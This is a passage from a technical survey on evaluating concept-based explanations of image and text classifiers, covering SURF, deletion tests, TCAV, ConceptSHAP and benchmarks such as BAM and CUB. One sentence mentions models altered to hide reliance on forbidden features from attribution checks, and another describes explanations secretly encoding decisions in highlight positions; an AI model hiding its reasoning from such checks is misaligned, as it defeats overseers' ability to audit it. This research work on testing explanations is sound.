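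Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can push a model's representations outside their natural region. Suppose all natural representations of a class lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both natural points, gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle at a distance of about 1.41 from the origin. They prove that mixing coordinates this way eventually leaves the natural region unless the region is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured such departures for three common techniques, including reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder.

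A departure is harmless if the later layers ignore the direction of the change. But it can activate a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, and the output may then change exactly as the analyst predicted, but for the wrong reason.

Analysts can check whether altered representations differ from those a model normally produces. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared altered representations in the language model Gemma 3 with natural ones and concluded that they stayed within the normal range. The figures leave some doubt, because the altered representations' cosine similarity to the unaltered ones exceeded 0.99, which could still be below the 0.997 that 95 per cent of natural pairs reached. The control is more convincing, because the same changes at the next position in the text moved the representation about as far but had a markedly different effect on the output,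 so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the result.

Attribution has had the baseline and off-distribution problems for years, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. Researchers have altered a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide its reliance on features it should not use. Hidden directions add further difficulties. Removing one direction also changes any others that overlap with it, whereas blanking a pixel leaves the other pixels unchanged. A person can judge how strange a photograph with a grey square looks, but can't do the same for a vector such as (0.24, −0.32). Unlike a pixel, a concept direction is also an estimate, so if deleting "stripes" has no effect, the model may ignore stripes or the direction may have missed them.

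Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and propose SURF, a score that doesn't require deletion. Some text benchmarks change one concept by rewriting the input instead of editing the hidden space.

### Labels, whole classes and missing answers

Someone has to label examples to test whether a direction represents the concept it is named after. Kumar and Ahuja call such labels costly and subjective, and add that a fixed vocabulary may leave out what the model uses. ERASER also needed people to mark words, but those words were part of the model's input, whereas a labelled concept may have no clear counterpart inside the model.

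Even with expert labels, a concept activation vector (CAV) may not capture its concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and looked for 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, that experts had labelled in skin photographs. With random photographs as the contrast, the classifiers that define the CAVs were right only 50 to 65 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when the contrast images were ones the experts had marked as lacking the concept. Classifiers for dark corners, dark borders and rulers, which have no medical meaning, reached 80 to 90 per cent. If a test found "irregular streaks" unimportant in this model, that would be weak evidence that the model ignores streaks, because the CAV hardly captures them.

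Many concept explanations are global, meaning that they describe a whole class, but some can be broken down into scores for individual images. This weakens another common objection, that there is no single image to check them against. The TCAV score summarises one sensitivity per image, and Fel and colleagues compute importance for each image separately. For the class "lemon", they found that the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90 per cent of the images. When "pile of round, yellow objects" mattered most, the model was right only 40 per cent of the time. The individual scores show exceptions and errors that are lost in a global statement that the model recognises lemons by their peel.

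A more serious problem is that there is no known correct answer to compare an explanation with. If people already knew which concepts a large network uses and how much each one matters, they wouldn't need an explanation. Heatmaps have the same problem. Researchers can build artificial cases with a known answer, or check that a faithfulness score gets worse when they replace the explanation with random numbers. Neither method shows that a particular explanation of a real model is right.

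### Why approval is not evidence of faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argue against evaluating an explanation by asking people whether it looks right, even when no correct answer exists. People don't know the model's computation, so they cannot judge whether the explanation matches it. They can only compare the explanation with how they would have decided themselves. The zoologist's approval of "grey fur" therefore showed only that the explanation was plausible.

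Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using the task's correct answers to score faithfulness. An explanation of a wrong prediction should show what went wrong, but a test that rewards sensible reasons would give it a low score for doing so. They also say that the claim that a model is interpretable by design needs testing like any other.

Their more surprising warning is that an explanation can pass a test of whether it helps people without showing how the model reached its decision. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong, so the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model is right on 80 of 100 questions. A user who trusts every answer makes 20 mistakes, while a user who distrusts every answer with highlighted punctuation makes none.

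This example is extreme, but the reasoning applies whenever explanations look a little better for correct answers than for wrong ones. Experiments with people are still worthwhile, because a gain in performance is evidence that an explanation is useful, but faithfulness has to be tested separately.

Some data support treating faithfulness and plausibility separately. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* scored 200 concepts from a small language model, half of them single neurons and half from a sparse autoencoder. Faithfulness measures correlated with readability measures at only 0.0 to 0.3. However, readability is not the same as plausibility. The faithfulness measures also correlated with one another at only about 0.5, so noise may partly explain their weak correlation with readability.

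*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in explanations that language models wrote about their own answers. GPT-4o rated the plausibility, and by the paper's own account the sample was small. Larger models tended to write better explanations, so general ability may account for much of the correlation. If so, the correlation would not help a reader decide which of two explanations of the same model to believe.

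### When a faithful explanation is useless

Jacovi and Goldberg later described the opposite failure in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. In some text classifiers, one component highlights words and a second classifies the text using only those words. Researchers had counted the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because the second component receives no other input. But the first component could determine the answer itself and signal it through its choice of words to highlight, for instance by highlighting words near the start of a text for one answer and near the end for the other.

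To test whether a system could encode its decision in the pattern of words it highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on that pattern without the words. For film reviews, where guessing would be right half the time, the classifier recovered one system's decisions in 69 per cent of cases and another's in 54 per cent. The patterns therefore contained information about the decisions, though this doesn't prove that the systems used them as a code. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation must be not only faithful but also true in the sense in which readers will understand it.

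Moshkovitz and colleagues go further, arguing that an explanation has value only if the people who receive it can understand it and act on it. In their view, faithfulness is usually necessary, but a correct explanation can still be too coarse to be informative, and a method that displays a model's internal representations achieves little if it doesn't change any decisions.

The two positions are mostly compatible. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that usefulness is worth measuring for some purposes, and Moshkovitz and colleagues want faithfulness tested rigorously. They would differ most over the system that highlights commas. It succeeds by a purely practical standard because it helps its users, but it would fail someone who relied on the highlighted words to repair the model or contest a decision in court.

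Moshkovitz and colleagues also limit their criticism to methods presented as helping particular people, and exempt research that studies a model's internals for their own sake. By that standard, "direction 217: 0.9" is not good enough for a zoologist who needs to know when to distrust the wolf classifier, but it may be for a researcher studying how the network represents snow.

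## Faithfulness scores computed from the trained model

A faithfulness score needs no labelled concepts if it compares a model only with itself. An analyst can remove concepts and record how the output changes, or use a function called a surrogate to predict the output from the concepts alone and measure the error. Kumar and Ahuja reviewed seven methods that find concepts without labels and found that each came with its own measure and that nobody had compared the measures.

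### Removing concepts

To evaluate ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues adapted two measures from heatmaps: the smallest set of concepts that is enough for the model to predict the correct class, and the smallest set whose removal causes an error. They cut 1,000 ImageNet photographs into segments, assigned each segment to the most similar concept, and added or removed concepts in order of TCAV score. The top five concepts alone restored roughly 80 per cent of the original accuracy. Removing them made the model misclassify more than 80 per cent of the photographs it had classified correctly.

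They also pasted pieces of the top four concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the model classified more than 80 per cent of these pictures correctly, so scattered patches of zebra skin were enough for it to predict "zebra". This is good evidence that the concepts are sufficient, but it also shows how readily a network assigns a definite class to a picture unlike any photograph.

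Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT inside the model. They ranked the same concepts by Sobol index and separately by TCAV score, removed them in each order, and recorded the class logit. On more than 100,000 images, the logit fell faster in the Sobol order. Since both orders contain the same concepts, the result supports the Sobol index as a way to rank concepts, but doesn't show whether they are the right concepts. The test also favours the Sobol index, because CRAFT computes it by shrinking the amounts of the concepts inside the model, sometimes to zero, which removes them as the test does.

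Three later methods changed the test again. *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, 2023) introduced CDISCO, which looks for perpendicular directions along which the activations vary a lot. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) treats a concept as a subspace made up of several directions instead of a single direction. HU-MCD builds on MCD but first cuts the images up with a ready-made segmentation model. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), this approach is good at finding whole objects and backgrounds, such as "airplane tail" or "sky", but has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes.

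The table lists the measures that Kumar and Ahuja found. The last two rows are surrogate measures, including the one for ConceptSHAP, a method described below.

| Method | What the analyst does | What the analyst records |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Paints the concept's pixels grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Fills the concept's pixels with invented surroundings | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Masks the pixels so that the network largely ignores them | Accuracy |
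| CDISCO, first test | Paints the concept's pixels grey | Number of classes that lose more than 80 per cent of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Sets the weights tied to the concept to zero | Accuracy |
| CRAFT | Sets the amount of the concept to zero | Class logit |
| ICE | Rebuilds the activations from the concepts | Share of labels kept; relative error of one logit |
| ConceptSHAP | Trains a small network to rebuild the activations | Accuracy relative to the model's |

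Results from different rows can't be compared, even when the removal is the same. Suppose removing "dirt" lowers the logit for "shovel" from 9 to 6, and the runner-up class has a logit of 5. A test that measures logits shows a drop of 3, but one that measures accuracy shows no change because "shovel" still has the highest logit.

More recent papers have begun to use the same two scores, concept insertion and concept deletion, both scaled so that higher is better. *FACE* (2025) compared its own method with ICE and CRAFT on a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. Insertion scores were close together (0.908 for ICE, 0.932 for CRAFT and 0.969 for FACE), while deletion scores were far apart (0.484, 0.752 and 0.891, in the same order). *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) found the same pattern for a classifier of retinal photographs. Insertion was 0.980 for all four methods tested, and deletion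 ranged from 0.455 for ICE to 0.954 for the paper's own method. The ranking in the retinal test therefore depends almost entirely on deletion, although there is no agreed definition of removing a concept.

### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

A surrogate measure does not change the input. To evaluate ICE, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the activations from 5 to 50 concepts and passed them through the rest of the network. They computed the share of images that kept their label and the relative error, which is the total change in the logits divided by the total size of the original logits. If two images have logits of 10 and 5 and the rebuilt activations give 9 and 6, the relative error is 2/15, or about 0.13.

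Both scores cover only a small part of the output. The relative error uses only the logit of the correct class, and for the label score Zhang and colleagues considered only the top five of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates. They also proposed making the explanation perfectly faithful by discarding the original late layers and using the rebuilt version as the model. With 30 or more concepts, this lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent.

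ConceptSHAP comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted to know whether a list of concepts is complete, meaning that it contains enough information to recover the model's decisions. The score is

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance),

where A_model is the model's accuracy, A_chance is the accuracy of guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy anyone could reach from the concept amounts alone. To estimate A_concepts, a small network with 500 hidden units learns to turn the amounts back into activations, and the original late layers compute the answer from these. Four concepts from a classifier of film reviews reached a completeness of 0.97. The classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time and guessing would be right half the time, so the surrogate must have been right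 about 89 per cent of the time.

Measuring completeness can reveal a failure that a list of individually important concepts would hide. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present, where each concept occurs independently in half of the inputs. If there are two concepts, knowing only one leaves either answer equally likely, so each concept has a completeness of 0 alone, but the two together have a completeness of 1. ConceptSHAP divides the credit using Shapley values from game theory, which average how much a concept adds to completeness over all the orders in which the concepts could join the list. Here, whichever concept joins second raises completeness from 0 to 1, so each receives 0.5.

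A concept's share of completeness can differ from its effect on the output. For the film reviews, the model's average score was 0.516, where low means negative. Adding excerpts typical of one negative concept lowered the score to 0.103, while adding excerpts typical of another lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the second concept had the larger ConceptSHAP value (0.306 against 0.280). Yeh and colleagues suspect that the second concept helps detect mildly negative reviews.

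The formula also measures how often the surrogate is correct, not how often it agrees with the model. If the model and the surrogate are each right on 90 of 100 reviews, completeness is 1, even if they make mistakes on different reviews and so disagree on 20.

### How SURF works

Kumar and Ahuja published their alternative, SURF (for "surrogate faithfulness"), at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026. They start from three requirements:

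- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the calculation a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the output. If that calculation needs a neural network, the reader still doesn't know how the model reached its answer.
- It should use every part of the explanation. ICE's and ConceptSHAP's surrogates use the concepts and ignore the importances, so an explanation could list absurd importances without losing any points.
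- The score should cover all the outputs, not just the winning class.

The SURF surrogate multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance and adds up the results. For an image x and a class c with K concepts,

ŷ_c(x) = α_c1 · a_c1(x) + … + α_cK · a_cK(x),

where a is the amount of a concept in the image and α is its importance for the class. Suppose the explanation for "shovel" gives "dirt" an importance of 1.5 and "ski pants" an importance of 2, and a photograph contains 2 units of the first and 1 of the second. The surrogate's logit is 1.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 5. If the model's own logit is 6, the error is 1.

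SURF reports two errors. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the model's logits and the surrogate's over all images and classes. For the probability error, Kumar and Ahuja convert both sets of logits to probabilities, add up the absolute differences and halve the sum. This gives the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two sets match. For example, if the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, both put the same class first, so top-1 agreement is perfect. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and half their sum gives a probability error of 0.2.

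They use both the logit error and the probability error because each has a weakness. The size of logits varies from model to model, so a logit error of 3 is hard to interpret. It can also be harmless, since adding 3 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The probability error lies between 0 and 1, but it depends mostly on the predicted class and can hide errors in the other classes.

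### Random explanations as a check

Kumar and Ahuja checked the measures on three explanations whose order of faithfulness is known in advance. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to sort photographs into 101 categories and explained its final layer. The first explanation is perfect because it copies that layer. The second keeps the right concepts but gives them random importances, and the third has random concepts as well. A sound measure should score each explanation worse than the one before. The table shows top-1 agreement, with the probability error in brackets.

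| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% (0.000) | 9.0% (0.865) | 100% (0.000) |
| Random importances | 100% (0.000) | 9.0% (0.865) | 97.5% (0.862) |
| Random concepts and importances | 3.3% (0.882) | 97.6% (0.125) | 1.3% (0.883) |

ICE's measure doesn't detect the random importances, and ConceptSHAP's measure rates random concepts above the perfect explanation. Only SURF ranks all three explanations correctly.

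The ConceptSHAP result is the most striking and needs the most careful interpretation. Kumar and Ahuja's network was large enough, in principle, to turn the perfect explanation into exactly the right logits, so the 9.0 per cent probably means that training failed to find the solution. This is a weakness of the measure, because the definition of completeness assumes the best possible mapping, and an analyst only has the one that training produced. But the higher score for random concepts also depends on how the network was trained. When they used a different error function, top-1 agreement was about 6 per cent for both explanations, and the average logit error was correctly lower for the perfect explanation (0.54) than for the random one (1.72).

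SURF could hardly have failed on the perfect explanation, because that explanation is the model's own final linear layer written in SURF's format. In this layer, each class has a vector of weights, and the logit is the length of that vector times the activation along its direction. According to the supplement, the perfect explanation uses this direction as the class's only concept and the length as its importance.

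ICE's measure doesn't depend on the importances assigned to concepts, but this is also less of a problem for ICE than for other methods. At the final layer, ICE's importances follow directly from its concepts and the model's weights, so they are wrong only if the concepts are. CRAFT estimates importances in a separate step, which can add errors.

The table also gives reason to be cautious about SURF. With random importances, the surrogate still predicts the model's top class in 97.5 per cent of cases, but its probability error (0.862) is almost as bad as for pure noise (0.883). A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives one of 101 classes a logit of 7 and the others 0, so the top class has a probability of 0.92. If an explanation is exact except that every importance is ten times too small, the logits become 0.7 and 0, and the top class's probability falls to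 0.02. The probability error is then 0.90, even though the relative importances are right.

### Seven methods with five concepts each

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods, allowing each five concepts per output. They used the ResNet-50, two other image classifiers (VGG11 and InceptionV3), and a MobileNetV2 trained to predict which of a list of attributes a face has. For the attributes, the table gives the share of yes-or-no predictions on which the surrogate's matched the model's.

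| Method | Probability error, ResNet-50 | Top-1 agreement, ResNet-50 | Probability error, VGG11 | Probability error, InceptionV3 | Agreement on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.567 | 0.226 | 81.9% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | – | – | – |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.738 | 0.327 | 96.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.616 | 0.595 | 76.1% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.844 | 0.652 | 19.6% |
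| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.884 | 0.754 | 51.0% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.936 | 0.847 | 50.7% |

In another task, a vision transformer estimated people's ages from photographs. Only the sparse autoencoder and CDISCO could be adapted to it. The sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the model's estimates by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's differed by 32.6 years. The model's own estimates differed from people's true ages by 5.14 years.

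The sparse autoencoder has the lowest probability error on all three classifiers, but it comes behind MCD on the attributes. On InceptionV3, its surrogate matches the model's top class in 72.0 per cent of cases, against 89.1 per cent for MCD. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful, but they set no threshold, so the conclusion depends on how much error a user will accept. A probability error of 0.195 would be serious in a medical classifier whose probabilities guide treatment, but perhaps tolerable for someone who wants to know why a picture was labelled "shovel".

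The ranking also depends on the number of concepts. HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD when both use few concepts, but MCD overtakes it as concepts are added. The paper that introduced HU-MCD claimed an advantage over MCD based on a deletion test, but by SURF's standard that advantage holds only when there are few concepts. Both methods improve steadily with more concepts and then level off, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest using this leveling off to choose the number of concepts. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improve or get worse as concepts are added. Zhang and colleagues had found that ICE became more faithful with more concepts, but they scored each set of concepts mainly on the class it came from.

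### What the ranking depends on

Part of the difference between methods comes from how they define importance. SURF treats importance as a coefficient to multiply by the amount of the concept. CRAFT's Sobol index is a share of variance, and for the earlier class score, three times concept A plus concept B, the indices were 0.9 and 0.1. The model's logit is 4 both for an image with one unit of each concept and for an image with no A and four units of B, but the SURF surrogate gives 1.0 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The indices are correct as shares of variance, but a sum that uses them as coefficients will not reproduce the model. ConceptSHAP's shares of completeness have the same problem.

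This mismatch probably accounts for much of CRAFT's poor result. On the ResNet-50, its surrogate finds the right class in 90.6 per cent of cases, but its probability error is close to that of noise, as would happen if the logits were far too small. On the face attributes, it agrees with the model only 19.6 per cent of the time, far below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Neither CRAFT's concept amounts nor its Sobol indices can be negative, so the surrogate can rarely produce the negative logit that means "absent".

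Kumar and Ahuja reasonably answer that a reader who sees "A: 0.9, B: 0.1" may well try to add the numbers up, and will get the wrong result. So the low score shows that people can't calculate the output from CRAFT's numbers, but not that CRAFT found the wrong concepts or ranked them badly.

Kumar and Ahuja also had to adapt the other methods, as the supplement describes. They set the importances for MCD and HU-MCD themselves, using a formula that fits their surrogate. They adapted ConceptSHAP from someone else's version of the code and rewrote a missing part of CDISCO. "Five concepts" also means different things for different methods. An MCD concept can contain many directions, each with its own term in the sum. The sparse autoencoder learned 505 concepts for the 101 classes together and used five at a time, so it could draw on any of the 505 to explain any class.

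ICE, CRAFT and MCD, by contrast, learn the concepts for "cow" from pictures of cows. SURF then uses these concepts to compute a "cow" logit for pictures of chairs and aeroplanes, which the methods were not designed to explain. Kumar and Ahuja say this is one of the main causes of the large errors. It is probably the main cause for ICE, whose importances are proper coefficients at the final layer. Scoring all classes is still defensible, because a model's confidence in "cow" depends on how low the other logits are. But ICE's score of 0.628 could understate its faithfulness for a user who only wants to know what counts towards "cow" in pictures of cows.

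Deletion and SURF also rank ICE and CRAFT in opposite orders. CRAFT did much better than ICE on the deletion score in *FACE*, but worse on SURF. Each method does better on the test that most resembles its own definition of importance, which may explain the reversal, but the networks and images were also different.

SURF does not measure readability, and Kumar and Ahuja say that it should be paired with a test that does. Their perfect explanation has no error, but readers learn nothing from it because it has a single concept per class, which for "cow" amounts to everything that the final layer counts as evidence for a cow.

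SURF also covers only the final layer, where the output really is a weighted sum. This is the easiest part of a network to explain, and most of the computation happens before it. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, offer a way to think about earlier layers by separating the possible sources of error. The reconstruction error is the distance between the rebuilt activations and the original ones. The fidelity error is the resulting change in the output, much as in ICE's test. The completeness error is what would remain if the best possible function computed the output from the concepts. They prove that

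completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the largest factor by which the rest of the model can magnify a change in the activations. For the cow model with the logit 3·h1 + h2, L is √10, or about 3.16. If the concepts rebuild (2, 1) as (1.9, 1), the reconstruction error is 0.1 and the logit changes by 0.3, just inside the limit of 0.316. The guarantee works in one direction only. A small reconstruction error ensures a small fidelity error if L isn't too large, but a large reconstruction error may be harmless, because the concepts may have lost only information that the model ignores.

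Adding up separate contributions can introduce another error, which Kůr and colleagues call the additivity error. It is zero when both the reconstruction and the rest of the model are linear, as they are for ICE at the final layer. At earlier layers, it depends on how nonlinear the rest of the model is. A single SURF score combines the fidelity and additivity errors, so a poor result could mean that the concepts lost information or that their weights don't add up. Reporting the two errors separately would distinguish these cases. The proofs cover contributions computed by adding a concept, removing it or multiplying its amount by a gradient, so they don't show how to turn a Sobol index into a term of a sum.

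## Image tests in which the right concepts are known

The scores in the previous section compare a model with itself, so they can't show whether a direction labelled "dirt" stands for something else. Other tests use images whose concepts are known, either because researchers built the images and chose which concept predicts the class, or because annotators recorded which concepts a photograph contains and where. An explanation scores well if it agrees with this information. But the network may not have learned to use the concept that predicts the class in the data.

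### Photographs with captions

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written at the bottom. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. With no noise, every photograph of a cab has the word "cab" on it. At a noise level of 0.3, each photograph has a 30 per cent chance of having a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the correct one.

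When the captions are always right, a network can use either the picture or the caption to find the answer, and the data don't show which it uses. Kim and colleagues therefore tested each network on photographs without captions. Accuracy on these photographs measures how well the network manages with the picture alone, so low accuracy means that it needed the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for the picture and the caption, using one CAV trained on the pictures and another trained on captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

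For cabs, accuracy without captions stayed high at every noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. Testing accuracy without captions was necessary because anyone who assumed that a network trained on perfect captions must use them would have marked a correct TCAV score for cabs as wrong.

The evidence is still limited to graphs for two classes and four networks, with no measure of how closely the scores and the accuracies agree. High accuracy without captions also shows only that the picture is enough for the network to classify the image. A network that uses both cues might lose little accuracy when either is removed, like the wolf classifier with two patches of snow. Kim and colleagues therefore call their ground truth approximate.

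### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduced a larger test called BAM. They cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. With 1,000 images for each combination, this made 100,000 images. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene. Yang and Kim then checked what each network needed (guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time):

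| Accuracy | Whole image | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object network | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Scene network | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Nobody knows exactly how much a dog matters to either network, but it clearly matters more to the object network. The model contrast score is therefore the importance a method gives to a concept in the object network minus the importance it gives to the same concept in the scene network. If TCAV scored "dog" at 0.9 in the object network and 0.2 in the scene network (invented numbers), the contrast would be 0.7. Without the subtraction, a useless method that always gave a score of zero would look perfect on the scene network.

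TCAV had the highest contrast, closely followed by Grad-CAM, a heatmap method. Their order means little, because a TCAV score is a share of images and a heatmap's score is the average value of the pixels in one region, so a difference of 0.3 in one isn't equivalent to a difference of 0.3 in the other.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks. For the first, they pasted a dog into every bamboo forest and no other scene, for the second into two kinds of scene, and so on up to all ten. The dog therefore became a less useful clue to bamboo forests with each network, and no clue by the tenth. Yang and Kim measured how much accuracy on bamboo forests fell when the dog was missing, and correlated this with each method's score for the dog. TCAV again had the highest correlation, just ahead of Grad-CAM, and the scores of the other heatmap methods changed much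 less.

However, accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points in the first six networks and by at most 2 in the last four. The correlation therefore depends mainly on whether a method detects that one sudden change, and is weak evidence that it can rank ten degrees of importance.

TCAV was the only concept method in the comparison, and BAM's other two measures don't apply to it because they compare explanations of individual images. The task was also easy, since Yang and Kim supplied the concept, dogs. They trained the CAV on 100 scenes with a pasted dog and 100 with no pasted object. The resulting direction could represent dogs or just any pasted object, and a high contrast score doesn't show which.

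Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails a simple test like BAM will probably fail harder ones, but accept that passing guarantees nothing about real images. In their 2022 overview, Yeh and colleagues add that BAM can check only the concepts and models it contains. Nicolson and colleagues object to using real photographs because it is hard to establish how the concepts in them relate to the classes or how similar the concepts are to one another.

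### Information that a network has but doesn't use

Artificial images give researchers more control. *Best of both worlds* (2021) used a very simple dataset called BARS to train one network to recognise orientation and another to recognise colour, and both classified every test image correctly. The paper then trained CAVs for both concepts in both networks and measured how well each CAV separated images with the concept from images without it, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

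In the orientation network, the CAVs for colour scored 100 at all three layers, although the network did not need colour for its task. In the colour network, the CAVs for orientation scored 59.1, 54.0 and 50.8. An accurate CAV is therefore evidence that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the information affects its output.

The red triangles described earlier came from Elements, a dataset that Nicolson and colleagues designed to separate these two questions. Each image contains several objects, each with its own shape, colour and texture. A network that has to find striped triangles can't succeed by looking for stripes anywhere in the image, so high accuracy is good evidence that it combines the concepts as intended.

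Knowing the rule also helps when two results conflict. For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another, although CAVs for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer. A cross shouldn't make the network more likely to answer "square", so the positive score is misleading if the network learned the rule. TCAV did better with position. For "striped triangles on the left", it gave high scores to stripes on the left, while the scores for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random directions.

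Methods that find their own concepts need a different test. In their 2019 paper on ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues drew images with up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the class. They then looked at the six image regions closest to each concept their method found. For every concept, all six regions contained the same shape, which was one of the five that determined the class.

Some tests measure how sensitive a network is to a concept without relying on the design of the data. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) proposed two datasets with two copies of every image, one with a concept and one without. For example, an analyst can run a network on a photograph with normal contrast and again with increased contrast. The difference between the predictions shows how sensitive the network is to contrast in that photograph. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*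 (2019) used the same idea to compute reference values on several datasets, including BARS, and compared TCAV's results with those values. *FunnyBirds* (2023) tests parts instead of concepts, by comparing the parts of artificial birds that an explanation marks with the parts known to be important.

### A benchmark on photographs of birds

In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested post-hoc concept bottleneck models on CUB, the collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. These models add a bottleneck to an already trained network. The method trains one CAV for each of 112 concepts, such as "white throat", and uses it to compute how much of the concept an image contains. A final layer then scores each species with its own weighted sum of these values. In their reproduction, the bottleneck reduced accuracy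 from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

They propose three metrics:

- The global importance metric takes the 200 weights that link a concept to the species and compares them with the annotators' values for the same species. It is a cosine similarity, so 1 means the same pattern and −1 the opposite. Two variants use the average concept values, either alone or multiplied by the weights.
- The existence metric ranks the concepts by their contribution to one prediction, which is the concept value times the weight. The score is the share of the top concepts that the annotators found in the image.
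- The location metric draws a heatmap for each top concept and marks the strongest twelfth of the image. The score is the share of concepts for which this area contains the labelled centre of the right body part, such as the throat for "white throat".

One of their examples is a photograph of an American redstart, a bird with a black throat. The existence score depends on how many of the top concepts one counts:

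| Rank | Concept | In the image? | Existence score down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White throat | no | 0 |
| 2 | White back | no | 0 |
| 3 | Plain head | yes | 0.33 |
| 4 | Black throat | yes | 0.50 |
| 5 | Mainly white | no | 0.40 |

Over the whole test set, the top concept was present in 49.3 per cent of the images, and the average score for the top five was 41.2 per cent. When the model predicted the right species, the figures were 55.4 and 45.8 per cent. Ranking the concepts by value alone raised the figure for the top concept to 84.3 per cent, but that ranking ignores the weights, so it doesn't show what determined the prediction.

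The top concept passed the location test in 13.3 per cent of cases, while a randomly chosen twelfth of the image would contain any given point 8.3 per cent of the time. When Aysel and colleagues enlarged the marked area to half of the image, the score was 59.0 per cent, against 50 per cent for a random half. The heatmaps therefore did little better than chance. But Aysel and colleagues had added the heatmaps to the original method, and they had to match many concepts to body parts themselves.

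The low existence scores are hard to interpret because a concept can support a prediction by being absent. If "white throat" has a value of −2 in a photograph and a weight of −1.5 for redstarts, its contribution is +3, and it may well top the list because the bird has no white throat. That is a sensible reason to answer "redstart", but the existence metric counts it as an error. It is unclear how many of the errors are of this kind.

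The global importance metric has a similar problem. The weights for "black eye" had a similarity of −0.63 with the annotations, one of the worst results. Most of the species presumably have black eyes, so the annotators' values would be close to 1 for most of them. Suppose there were three species, all with an annotated value of 1, and the weights were −1, −1 and −0.5. The similarity would be −0.96. Adding 2 to every weight raises the similarity to 0.98 but doesn't change the predictions, because every species' score changes by the same amount. A negative similarity for one concept is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it wrongly.

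Even so, it is hard to defend an explanation that lists "white throat" without showing whether the throat's presence or absence mattered. A post-hoc bottleneck computes its output from the concept values and weights, so the benchmark mostly tests whether the concept names fit. Aysel and colleagues suggest that the names go wrong because concepts are correlated with other features. For example, hoofed animals also tend to have four legs and eat grass, so a direction named "hooves" may respond when no hoof is visible. Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks, not measures of usefulness, and warn that researchers could tune their models to this one dataset.

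### One model, two probe datasets

CUB came with concept labels, but for many models an analyst has to use a separate set of labelled images, called a probe dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They explained the same ResNet18, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, with two photographic probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. They used the same explanation method each time, so any difference in the explanations had to come from the probe data.

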